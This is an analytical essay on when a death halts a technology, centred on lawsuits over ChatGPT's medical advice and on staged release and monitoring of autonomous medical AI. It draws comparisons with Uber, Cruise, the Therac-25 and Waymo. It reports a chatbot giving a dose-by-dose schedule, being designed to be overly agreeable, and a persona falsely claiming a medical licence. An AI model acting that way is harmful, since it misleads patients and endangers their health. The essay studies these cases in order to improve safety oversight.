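Without the messages, probably no one would have suspected that AI contributed to her death. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If 200 million people do, and 0.6 percent of them have epilepsy, roughly the worldwide rate, then 1.2 million of them have epilepsy. About one adult in 1,000 with epilepsy dies of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) each year, so about 1,200 of these users would die of it every year even if the chatbot never gave anyone bad advice, and one additional death would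 not stand out in the count. The case against OpenAI rests on a written record of what the patient asked, how the chatbot answered and what she did next, which is far better evidence than doctors had when they began to suspect thalidomide.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's medical advice

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that the lapse caused the injury. In answer to Winters, OpenAI argues, in effect, that it never took on a doctor's duties. Both suits try to get around this defence by accusing the company of practising medicine without a licence. The Wans' lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, argues that ChatGPT diagnosed their daughter, wrote a dose-by-dose schedule and adjusted it when she had seizures, which only a licensed professional may do.

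Both suits also treat ChatGPT as a defective product, claiming that its design made GPT-4o too agreeable and rewarded long conversations. The Wans point to OpenAI's own rules for its models, in which refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a fixed limit, while the restriction on medical advice is a default that users can get around in conversation. If that is accurate, it helps their case, because it suggests that the company could have made the medical restriction firmer and chose not to.

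Courts have settled little of this. The American law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the legal theories in an earlier suit against OpenAI untested, including the claim that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI will probably argue that the American constitution protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case over another company's chatbot, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies settled that case in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

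Several outlets described Winters's suit as the first over a chatbot's medical advice, but that depends on what counts as medical. The family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, had already sued OpenAI in May 2026 over advice about drugs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). They too asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health, according to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*. Another suit followed in October (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). The Wan case has joined a group of suits before one judge in San Francisco, so a single ruling there could affect many families.

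Governments have an easier task than families because they do not have to prove that advice killed a particular person. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead buyers about safety. The allegations include dangerous medical advice, harm to children and encouragement of violence. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on AI models that improve themselves (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Another 42 states are investigating the company.

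Pennsylvania has gone furthest in treating a chatbot as an unlicensed doctor. In May 2026 it asked a court to stop Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, from practising medicine. An investigator had searched for "psychiatry" and found a character that described itself as a doctor licensed in the state (Fortune (2026)). The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes a law that lets a court stop unlicensed practice without evidence of injury, so an order could come before any harm, as an FDA clinical hold can. A month after the suit, White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, found that chatbots on five websites run by other companies still claimed Pennsylvania medical licences.

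### What followed the chatbot suicides

Suits over suicide began earlier than those over medical advice and have changed products more, though only some of the measures that followed were halts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI over his death. The same day, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Character.AI faced similar suits, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died in 2024.

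| Measure | Date | What stopped | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law against therapy by AI | August 2025 | AI making therapeutic decisions | One use, in one state |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven companies | September 2025 | Nothing | None |
| Parental controls in ChatGPT, then a version for teenagers | September 2025 and August 2026 | Nothing, though teenagers' use became more limited | None |
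| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | Minors' conversations | One product, for one group of users |
| California law on companion chatbots | In force from January 2026 | Nothing; companies must respond to suicidal messages and remind minors to take breaks | None |

Character.AI's ban is the clearest halt, because the company stopped a popular use of its product after deaths and lawsuits, without a regulator's order. Adults could continue that use, much as Sarepta resumed its gene therapy for patients who could walk. Illinois's law stops a whole class of use, but legislators passed it before the Raine suit, in response to general worries about unqualified therapy, so it is weak evidence that a single death leads to a ban.

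### Driverless cars: Uber and Cruise

Driverless cars also replace a trained human's decisions with software, and there one injury did bring a halt, twice.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and they had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at her phone.

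Uber stopped its road tests in all four cities where it ran them, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. By then Uber's cars had driven perhaps 3 million miles. At the American average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.04 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a single death was a strong warning, but not enough to give a reliable rate. Uber resumed road tests on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and sold the driverless unit in 2020. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, which fits the experiments in which people blamed the human more when a human and a machine shared control.

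Other operators stopped briefly or not at all. Toyota paused its tests on public roads, and Boston asked nuTonomy to do the same. Waymo, Google's sister company, kept operating in the suburbs of Phoenix, a few miles from the crash, and opened a paid taxi service there within nine months.

The outcome of the second case depended on what the company told regulators. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

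California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not at first showing officials that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise insisted that it had shown them the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. As with the late reports in the Gelsinger case, the missing information extended doubts about one accident to everyone who ran the programme.

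Within two days of losing its permits, Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped paying for the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand, including in San Francisco. Each halt therefore affected only one company. Cruise's was permanent for its taxi business, though money contributed to that as much as the injury did.

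### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, is the standard example of software that killed patients. It could aim a weak beam of electrons directly at a patient, or a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. Earlier machines had physical safeguards that blocked the strong beam if the target was out of place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left several of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

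Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries. In the two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software registered only part of the correction and fired the strong beam without the target in place. The first of these patients received roughly 100 times the prescribed dose, while the machine's display indicated an underdose.

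Doctors were slow to recognise the cause because the machine usually worked. The clinic in Tyler had safely treated more than 500 patients with it. The first victim, in Georgia, complained at once of burning, but the manufacturer said an overdose was impossible. After the second accident, the manufacturer blamed a faulty switch. Until April 1986, it told hospitals that it knew of no similar cases. That month Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error by typing quickly.

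FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals went on using it with temporary precautions. In January 1987 another software fault injured a sixth patient, who died that April. In February 1987, about 20 months after the first overdose, FDA and its Canadian counterpart recommended that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. The halt covered one model, with only 11 machines in use, and lasted until later that year, when the manufacturer had corrected the software and added physical safeguards. Hospitals kept using other computer-controlled radiation machines throughout.

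Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the main investigation in 1993, put less weight on individual coding errors than on the manufacturer's confidence in its software and its failure to follow up reports. The same problems could delay recognition of harm from autonomous medical AI, whose errors would also be rare and whose records may show that everything went well.

### Has medicine had its single incident with AI?

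One possible reason nothing was halted after Wan's death is that harm seldom stops a general-purpose product. Most people use ChatGPT for other things, so switching it off would take away something they use without making them safer. The company can also change ChatGPT or retire a model while keeping the product available. Harm from wrong reassurance is also hard to see. Hansen cites a survey in which 52 percent of Americans had used AI to check symptoms, and a third of those said they would skip or delay care if it told them care was unnecessary. In hospital records, a patient who stayed at home for that reason looks like any other patient who came late.

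Tesla's Autopilot supports this explanation. It steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. In 2024 federal investigators linked its misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had by then recalled about 2 million cars, but the recall was a software update that strengthened warnings, and drivers kept using the feature.

The main evidence against this explanation is the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which regulators paused even though millions of people had received it. A large number of users does not protect a product if the injury is distinctive and somebody collects the reports and can halt the product. None of these conditions holds for ChatGPT's medical advice. SUDEP and embolisms are common, OpenAI has no duty to report them to the FDA as the maker of an approved device would, and no agency has issued a permit that it could suspend.

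The other explanation is that no known death involves a licensed system that makes medical decisions by itself, so the test has not happened yet. Wan chose to follow the schedule, using tablets that a doctor had prescribed for a different purpose, and nobody had authorised ChatGPT to set her dose. The Uber, Cruise and Therac-25 cases are closer to that of a licensed autonomous system, and in each one officials eventually told one company to stop.

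This second explanation fits the evidence better, although the absence of a known death among licensed systems means little while they treat so few patients. If it is right, the first death clearly traced to a licensed product would quickly halt that product. Utah, for example, could end Doctronic's agreement the same day. Whether the halt would spread to other products is less certain. Waymo kept operating after Uber's and Cruise's accidents partly because its cars ran on different software. Medical AI products may have more in common, since many are built on the same few language models, as Penda Health's was on OpenAI's. If investigators traced a death to the underlying model, regulators would have reason to question every medical product built on it, as they questioned every FAAH inhibitor after Rennes.

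## Releasing autonomous medical AI in stages

In a staged release, a company widens use in steps, and each step depends on safety results from the last. How much the company can learn from a step depends mostly on how many patients the step includes.

As in small drug trials, *n* decisions without a serious injury are consistent with a true risk of up to about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 such decisions, the true risk could still be about 1.2 percent. Excluding a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 decisions without a serious injury, or about 47,000 if one causes a serious injury.

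If each decision has a probability *p* of causing a death, the chance of at least one death in *N* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The last column of the table assumes a true risk of 1 in 100,000.

| Decisions | Highest risk that a clean record leaves possible | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | 0.25% |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 | 1.2% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 63% |
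| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

The first two rows match the numbers of patients whose renewals Utah wanted doctors to review in full. A stage that small will probably pass without a death even if the software is fairly dangerous. A stage large enough to show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 will probably include a death if the risk is close to that figure.

The rule of three covers only injuries that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed patients. The rule also fails when patients would suffer some of the same injuries anyway. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller suspected of harming the liver. Finding no liver injuries would have excluded risks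 above 2.4 per 1,000, but the researchers expected about 16 such injuries from other causes. They therefore added a comparison group of similar size. Utah's pilot has no such group.

Software adds a further difficulty because its makers keep changing it. Strictly, the count of clean cases starts again with every new version. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point about the driverless taxi company Waymo in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles in Waymo's safety record. Restarting the count after every small correction would be impractical, but carrying the whole record forward assumes that the change did no harm.

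### Detection lag

The number of patients a fault injures before anyone recognises it is roughly:

patients harmed = injury rate × patients per day × detection lag in days

Suppose a faulty update seriously injures one patient in 5,000, the program treats 20,000 patients a day, and doctors take 30 days to recognise the problem. The fault would injure 4 patients a day, or 120 in all. If the program treated only 200 patients a day, the fault would injure about one patient over the same 30 days.

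Slow release would reduce the number of people injured, but it would also delay discovery, because people usually need several similar cases to see a pattern. Suppose investigators need five cases and each report takes four weeks to reach them. At 20,000 patients a day, the fifth injury happens on the second day, and about 112 more patients are injured before the reports arrive. At 200 patients a day, the fifth injury happens after about four months, but only one more patient is likely to be injured before the reports arrive. At this slower pace, a stage of 1,000 patients would end after five days, with an 82 percent chance of no injuries.

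Faster reporting helps most once an AI is widely used. In the hypothetical example, cutting the reporting time from four weeks to two days would reduce the number of injured patients from about 117 to about 13.

Dangerous faults in medical products have taken months or years to identify or act on. Doctors took about five years to identify thalidomide as the cause of birth defects, and regulators took about 20 months to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Some of the faults may have arisen long after authorisation, so this figure may overstate how long they took to detect. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial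 Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 43 percent of 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for similar devices in general. That supports watching new products most closely in their first year. Most of these devices advise clinicians, who may catch errors that autonomous software would pass on to patients.

### Correlated failure

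Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding the same drug warning. About ten of them will get it wrong and put their patients at risk. If one program with the same 1 percent chance replaces all the doctors, there is a 1 percent chance that it puts at risk every patient to whom the warning applies, and otherwise no patient is at risk. The average risk is the same, but the program concentrates it in a rare event that would be much more likely to halt the technology's use.

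FDA's recall notice, *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, describes a fault in a new version of an insulin pump app, which Tandem released on 12 February 2024. The app sometimes crashed and restarted repeatedly, draining the pump's battery until the pump stopped delivering insulin. The recall began 35 days after the release and covered 85,863 devices. By mid-April the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. The fault had nothing to do with calculating doses, so tests of the software's medical judgement would have missed it.

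Tandem let customers keep their pumps and asked them to install a corrected version of the software, watching their batteries in the meantime. Surgeons cannot undo an operation, and doctors cannot remove a gene therapy vector from a patient, but a software company can stop a faulty version everywhere within hours. It also needs a safe version to replace the faulty one. Some pumps still lost power after Tandem's first correction, and the company released another in August, six months after the original fault.

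It is less clear whether products from different companies would fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the idea that models built from the same components are more likely to give correlated outputs. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared how leading models and a panel of doctors weighed competing values in clinical decisions. It found no evidence that the models were more alike than the doctors, but noted that a patient encounters only the model their clinic has installed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) showed that estimated agreement between models can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline for what independent answers would look like. General measurements of similarity would therefore be of little help to a regulator deciding, after a death, whether to suspend one product or every product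 built on similar models. Running the fatal case through the other products would be more informative.

### Testing the safeguards against the cases

Sentinel dosing, which might have limited the London antibody injuries to one man, is easy to copy in software. A company can release each new version to a small group of patients and wait before releasing it to everyone else. But some harms take longer to appear. In the Rennes trial, volunteers fell ill only after five or six daily doses. A two-week wait might reveal a dangerous drug interaction but not a thyroid dose that thins bones over years.

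Unlike a drug, software can also be tested in a stage where it makes decisions that nobody acts on. When Penda Health introduced its advisory software in Nairobi, the program also ran silently for clinicians who had no access to it, so that researchers could record the warnings it would have given (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) makes such silent use the second of four phases, after tests of the components and before trials with clinicians in control. A silent stage could cover 30,000 cases quickly without risk to patients. But because patients receive the doctors' decisions, it can show only where the software disagrees with doctors and not whether its decisions would cause injuries. It also doesn't show how the software will fit into a working clinic. At Penda, slow computer systems were delaying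 the advice, which was discovered only by observing clinicians at work.

The Pennsylvania gene therapy trial had a stopping rule, but FDA found that the team had continued after volunteers met the conditions for stopping. A rule therefore needs someone outside the team to apply it, or a mechanism that acts automatically. *ClinGuard* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating patients' care, proposes a "circuit breaker" that reduces the software's autonomy when safety measurements cross set limits. It would grant autonomy separately for each task, version and hospital unit, so a failure in one need not stop the others.

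Choosing the limit involves a trade-off. The table shows how two invented rules would work in a stage of 1,000 patients if reviewers recognised every serious injury the software caused.

| True risk of serious injury | Chance of stopping if one injury is enough | Chance of stopping if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 in 200 | 99% | 96% |

Stopping after one injury would halt a fairly safe product in one stage out of ten, but waiting for two would usually let through a product with a risk of 1 in 1,000. A company could reasonably pause to investigate after one injury and end the release after two, much as the Pennsylvania protocol distinguished pausing the study from halting it. Few clinical AI programs have rules this definite. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review, nobody has yet specified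 when a warning from routine monitoring should lead to a formal re-evaluation.

Lee and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirming evidence in time, so the company has to make the case for continued use. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also has a time limit, but it doesn't specify any evidence the company must produce.

Near-misses (errors caught before they hurt anyone) can give a warning much sooner than injuries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program makes a dangerous error in one case in 100 and that one such error in 100 injures someone. A stage of 1,000 cases would produce about ten near-misses and probably no injuries. Gene therapy researchers had hundreds of deaths and illnesses to learn from before 1999, but they reported few of them promptly. Such delays still happen. According to a 2026 Gizmodo article, the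 company HuidaGene disclosed a second gene therapy death only after the magazine Science had exposed the girl's death in Shanghai.

*The AI Adverse Event Problem Nobody Is Talking About*, in Becker's Hospital Review, calls for a mandatory, confidential register of AI errors modelled on aviation's system for near-misses. Confidentiality would probably bring in more reports, since lawyers search the FDA's public database for cases. It would do less to reassure patients, who were angry in 2000 because researchers had kept the bad results to themselves. Publishing the number and type of errors but withholding the names of those who report them would partly meet both needs.

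The London antibody trial is an argument for independent monitoring, because the agency that had approved the protocol also reviewed what went wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

A second AI could check every decision cheaply, but its ratings would currently be a poor basis for a halt. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an AI judge rated 50 percent of another system's decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 percent under the clinicians' reference standard. Agreement between the judge and that standard, beyond chance, was moderate on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (0.54, where 1 is perfect) but weak on whether a decision was unsafe (0.21). The clinicians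 also agreed with one another least about harm. An AI judge could still choose which cases a doctor should read first, which would probably find more errors than Utah's plan to review a random 5 to 10 percent.

Gelsinger's consent form did not mention the latest monkey results, and many Americans who took thalidomide in the early 1960s did not know it was experimental. Utah requires Doctronic to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Patients in an early stage could also be told how many people the current version has treated, what errors reviewers have found and how to reach a doctor. Advance warning softened people's judgements in the experiment on surgical complications. Consent still has limits, however. In Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026), the bioethicist Hank Greely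 says that experiments like the one in Shanghai should continue with appropriate care, but that "it's so easy to be blinded by hope".

Compensation has the least evidence behind it, because payments to victims did not clearly prevent a halt in any of the cases. But without an agreed way to pay, a company that supplies a language model might forbid medical uses after one expensive lawsuit, just as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers after the jaw implant lawsuits. The American Medical Association wants laws that would protect doctors who use AI products as intended and require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Insurance would provide the money, but patients would still have to prove that the software caused their injury. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven some vaccine manufacturers out of the market, Congress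 avoided that problem for many vaccine injuries by creating a fund that pays without proof of fault.

Starting where need is high and alternatives are poor has better support. The FDA eased its holds on gene therapy for SCID within months, partly because the children had few other options, while Americans abandoned the Johnson & Johnson vaccine when they could easily get another. But people with no other care are less free to refuse, which is why Wilson's team decided against testing its gene therapy on dying newborns. Places with few doctors also tend to have weak systems for noticing and reporting injuries, so injuries could take longest to detect there. Penda addressed this by quickly reviewing every case in which a patient was harmed, but that required clinics with good records.

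Waymo is the clearest recent example of a halt limited to one use. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after three had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other streets. By its own figures, its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles.

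The narrow halt followed a failed correction. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall in June. The rides resumed gradually from late July, but the cars drove into construction zones again. A regulator who limits a halt to one version or use takes the risk that the company has misidentified the cause. California has reduced that risk by requiring Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

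### A morbidity and mortality review for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues review a death or complication to find out what to change, without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for errors and near-misses that involve AI.

A clinician who notices a problem records the setting, the tool, the user's role, the clinical situation, what the user typed, what the software answered and what a safe answer would have been. The clinician also describes the actual or possible harm and the evidence that the answer was unsafe. Investigators then add what they can find out about the software's version, settings, logs and data source, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the error. If logs are missing, the reviewers continue and record the gap as a weakness that the hospital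 needs to fix.

Reviewers classify each failure by its trigger (the situation that exposed the weakness), its mechanism (how the software produced the risk), the clinical pathway (how care was affected) and the corrective action. Mui and colleagues tested the scheme on five invented cases, to which Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had given unsafe answers. Three of them show how it works:

| | Methotrexate refill | Antibiotic for a patient on warfarin | Refill of a contraceptive pill |
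|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records, and a bottle label with daily instead of weekly doses | A urinary infection in a patient taking a blood thinner | A patient who had once had an unexplained blood clot |
| Mechanism | The model accepted the label | The model missed a drug interaction | The model missed a reason not to prescribe |
| Clinical pathway | Possible fatal poisoning | Risk of serious bleeding | Risk of another clot |
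| Corrective action | An automatic check on dose frequency, and a pharmacist's review | An automatic interaction check, and a suggested alternative | A check of clotting history before any refill |

All three would be relevant to software like Doctronic's, which renews contraceptives and often has no access to a medical record. In the contraceptive case, the model was given the patient's history and still recommended 12 more months of the pill.

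Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but this is weak evidence that the scheme is reliable, because their initials match those of two of the framework's four authors and the cases were written to be clear. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice. They also expect reviewers to miss cases in which nobody realised AI was involved. Vendors may also control the logs and update the software so often that nobody can reproduce the error.

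The framework covers tools that clinicians and care teams use within health institutions. It excludes patients' own use of chatbots, so Bowen Wan's death would fall outside it. The process would need some changes for autonomous software, because the clinician who is supposed to notice the error and start the review would often be absent. A pharmacist or the patient would have to do this instead, or a check on later hospital admissions would have to reveal the error.

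Mui and colleagues want the reviewers to be independent of the software's developer and vendor, to have authority to assign corrections, and to follow a set threshold for telling regulators. American law can keep such reviews confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but also keeps the findings from injured patients. Because the review is designed for learning, a hospital would still need a separate stopping rule for deciding whether to keep the software running during the review.

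### Does slow release protect the field?

People who favour slow release often cite the history of gene therapy. Distillations describes the field as having collapsed "in a flash" after Gelsinger's death, and Science wrote in 2026 that the death had chilled research for nearly a decade. On this view, one early death could set autonomous medical AI back as much, so its makers should move slowly enough to avoid one.

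The argument depends on the assumption that one death can stop a whole field, which is possible but uncommon. Gene therapy's slump had several causes, and most formal halts since then have covered one company or one shared mechanism. Medical AI may be more exposed to a field-wide halt than most technologies, because its products are often built on the same language model. Investors and patients might also leave even if no regulator orders a halt.

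The case for releasing medical AI in stages assumes that slow release makes an early death less likely. Small stages reduce the number of patients exposed to a serious fault, but they cannot remove a rare risk because they are too small to reveal it. A company that treated 1,000 patients a year at a risk of 1 in 100,000 would probably have no death for decades, but only because it was treating so few people.

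Finally, the damage from a halt has to outweigh what patients lose by waiting. A simple model makes the comparison clearer. Suppose the software would save *S* lives a year in full use. Releasing it *t* years sooner saves *S* × *t* lives. If the hurry raises the probability of a field-wide halt by *q*, and such a halt lasts *L* years, the expected loss is *S* × *q* × *L*. *S* appears on both sides, so hurrying is better when

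t > q × L

If a halt would last ten years, releasing a year earlier is worthwhile unless it raises the probability of a halt by more than 10 percentage points. For a two-year halt, the limit is 50 points. FDA's holds on retroviral vectors in 2003 and FAAH drugs in 2016 lasted between about three months and a year, although some companies never resumed. Heart transplants took about ten years to revive, but surgeons were waiting for a better anti-rejection drug. The argument for slow release is therefore strongest if an incident would discourage work for many years, which is the kind of damage with the weakest evidence.

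The model leaves out patients whom a faulty early version would injure. It also assumes that *S* is positive. If the software makes more serious mistakes than the care it replaces, delay saves lives and the calculation is unnecessary.

### Does delay cost lives?

Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who run Doctronic, argue that patients are already dying under the present system. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* (2026), they attribute 125,000 deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed and point to waits of more than three weeks for a family doctor. They have an obvious commercial interest, and people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which easier renewals would only partly address. Still, the company does not oppose a staged release. Its founders wrote that they would "earn the right" to operate without review, so they disagree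 with critics mainly about how much evidence each stage should require.

*Our Penicillin Moment*, a Substack essay (alwaysoncall), compares medical AI with penicillin, which Alexander Fleming described in 1929 but nobody seriously developed as a treatment until 1939. The comparison shows that delay can kill, but the essay attributes the lost decade to a lack of interest. Safety rules did not cause the delay, and penicillin went through clinical trials before mass production.

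Delaying autonomous AI leads to more deaths only if AI makes fewer serious errors than the care patients would otherwise receive. In a JAMA essay in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania and his co-authors predicted that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical tasks by 2030. They also argued that once AI alone is better than doctors alone, adding a doctor makes care worse, because doctors will overrule correct advice more often than they catch mistakes (Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*). The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim remains unproven because the studies behind it used simulated cases, and Emanuel agrees that researchers need to test AI in real clinics. Two of the co-authors, Vinod and Neal Khosla, have investments or jobs in AI companies.

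The best experimental evidence comes from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, made 1,000 variations of them and asked specialists to rate the possible actions. Following the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. For a patient with no access to a doctor, even the worst of these models might therefore be better than no care.

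The comparison is less simple for a patient who already has a doctor. In a randomised part of the study, 101 American doctors wrote better treatment plans with AI than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. That fits Emanuel's argument. But the doctors often left out good suggestions from the AI, and plans that included them would have scored higher than either the doctor or the AI, so better ways of working together might beat full autonomy. Topol's objection applies here too, since the doctors treated no patients, and Lunde found that few studies measure what happens to patients.

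More than 80 percent of the severe errors in the study were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. Omissions are also the least likely errors to halt a technology, because the resulting injury looks like part of the patient's illness. Software could make many of them without people blaming it for any single death.

People may also reject software that makes fewer mistakes overall, because the mistakes it adds matter more to them than the ones it removes. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) illustrates this with invented values for a clinician who uses AI to look for cancer. Finding a cancer because of the AI earns 5 points, and missing one because of the AI loses 30. Suppose doctors alone would miss 100 cancers, and AI finds 50 of these but causes 10 new misses. Missed cancers fall by 40 percent, from 100 to 60, but the score is 50 × 5 − 10 × 30 = −50. A hospital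 that used these values would reject the AI, although someone who weighed all missed cancers equally would accept it. Emanuel concedes that the public forgives a death caused by a person a little more readily than one caused by a machine.

### Preparing for the first death

When an autonomous system is used at a large enough scale, someone will die. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told a technology conference that the company does not ask whether one of its cars will kill someone. "We say 'when.' And we plan for them," she said, according to Futurism. She expects society to accept such a death. If deaths are also inevitable with medical AI, a company that puts all its effort into avoiding the first one will be badly prepared when it happens.

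Reducing the risk of a fatal error still matters because it tends to delay the first death. Cutting that risk from 1 in 100,000 decisions to 1 in a million gives the company, on average, about 900,000 more decisions in which to collect evidence of benefit. Gene therapy had little such evidence in 1999, whereas by the time the Cutter injuries came to light in 1955, parents had already heard that Salk's vaccine prevented polio.

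Preparing for an incident mostly means arranging in advance what would be hard to arrange in the week after a death. The company has to be able to find every patient who received the same version and switch back to an earlier version it knows is safe. Outside reviewers need access to the logs from the start, and patients need a way to claim compensation. In 2021, FDA and CDC already had a system for collecting reports of injuries after vaccination, which helped them end the Johnson & Johnson pause within ten days, though it did not save the vaccine.

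The hardest thing to prepare is a comparison with ordinary care. Emanuel told Southwick that researchers know doctors often fail to diagnose patients properly, but don't know how often. If a program kills one patient in 200,000, its maker cannot show that doctors would have done worse unless someone has already counted the deaths doctors cause in the same task.
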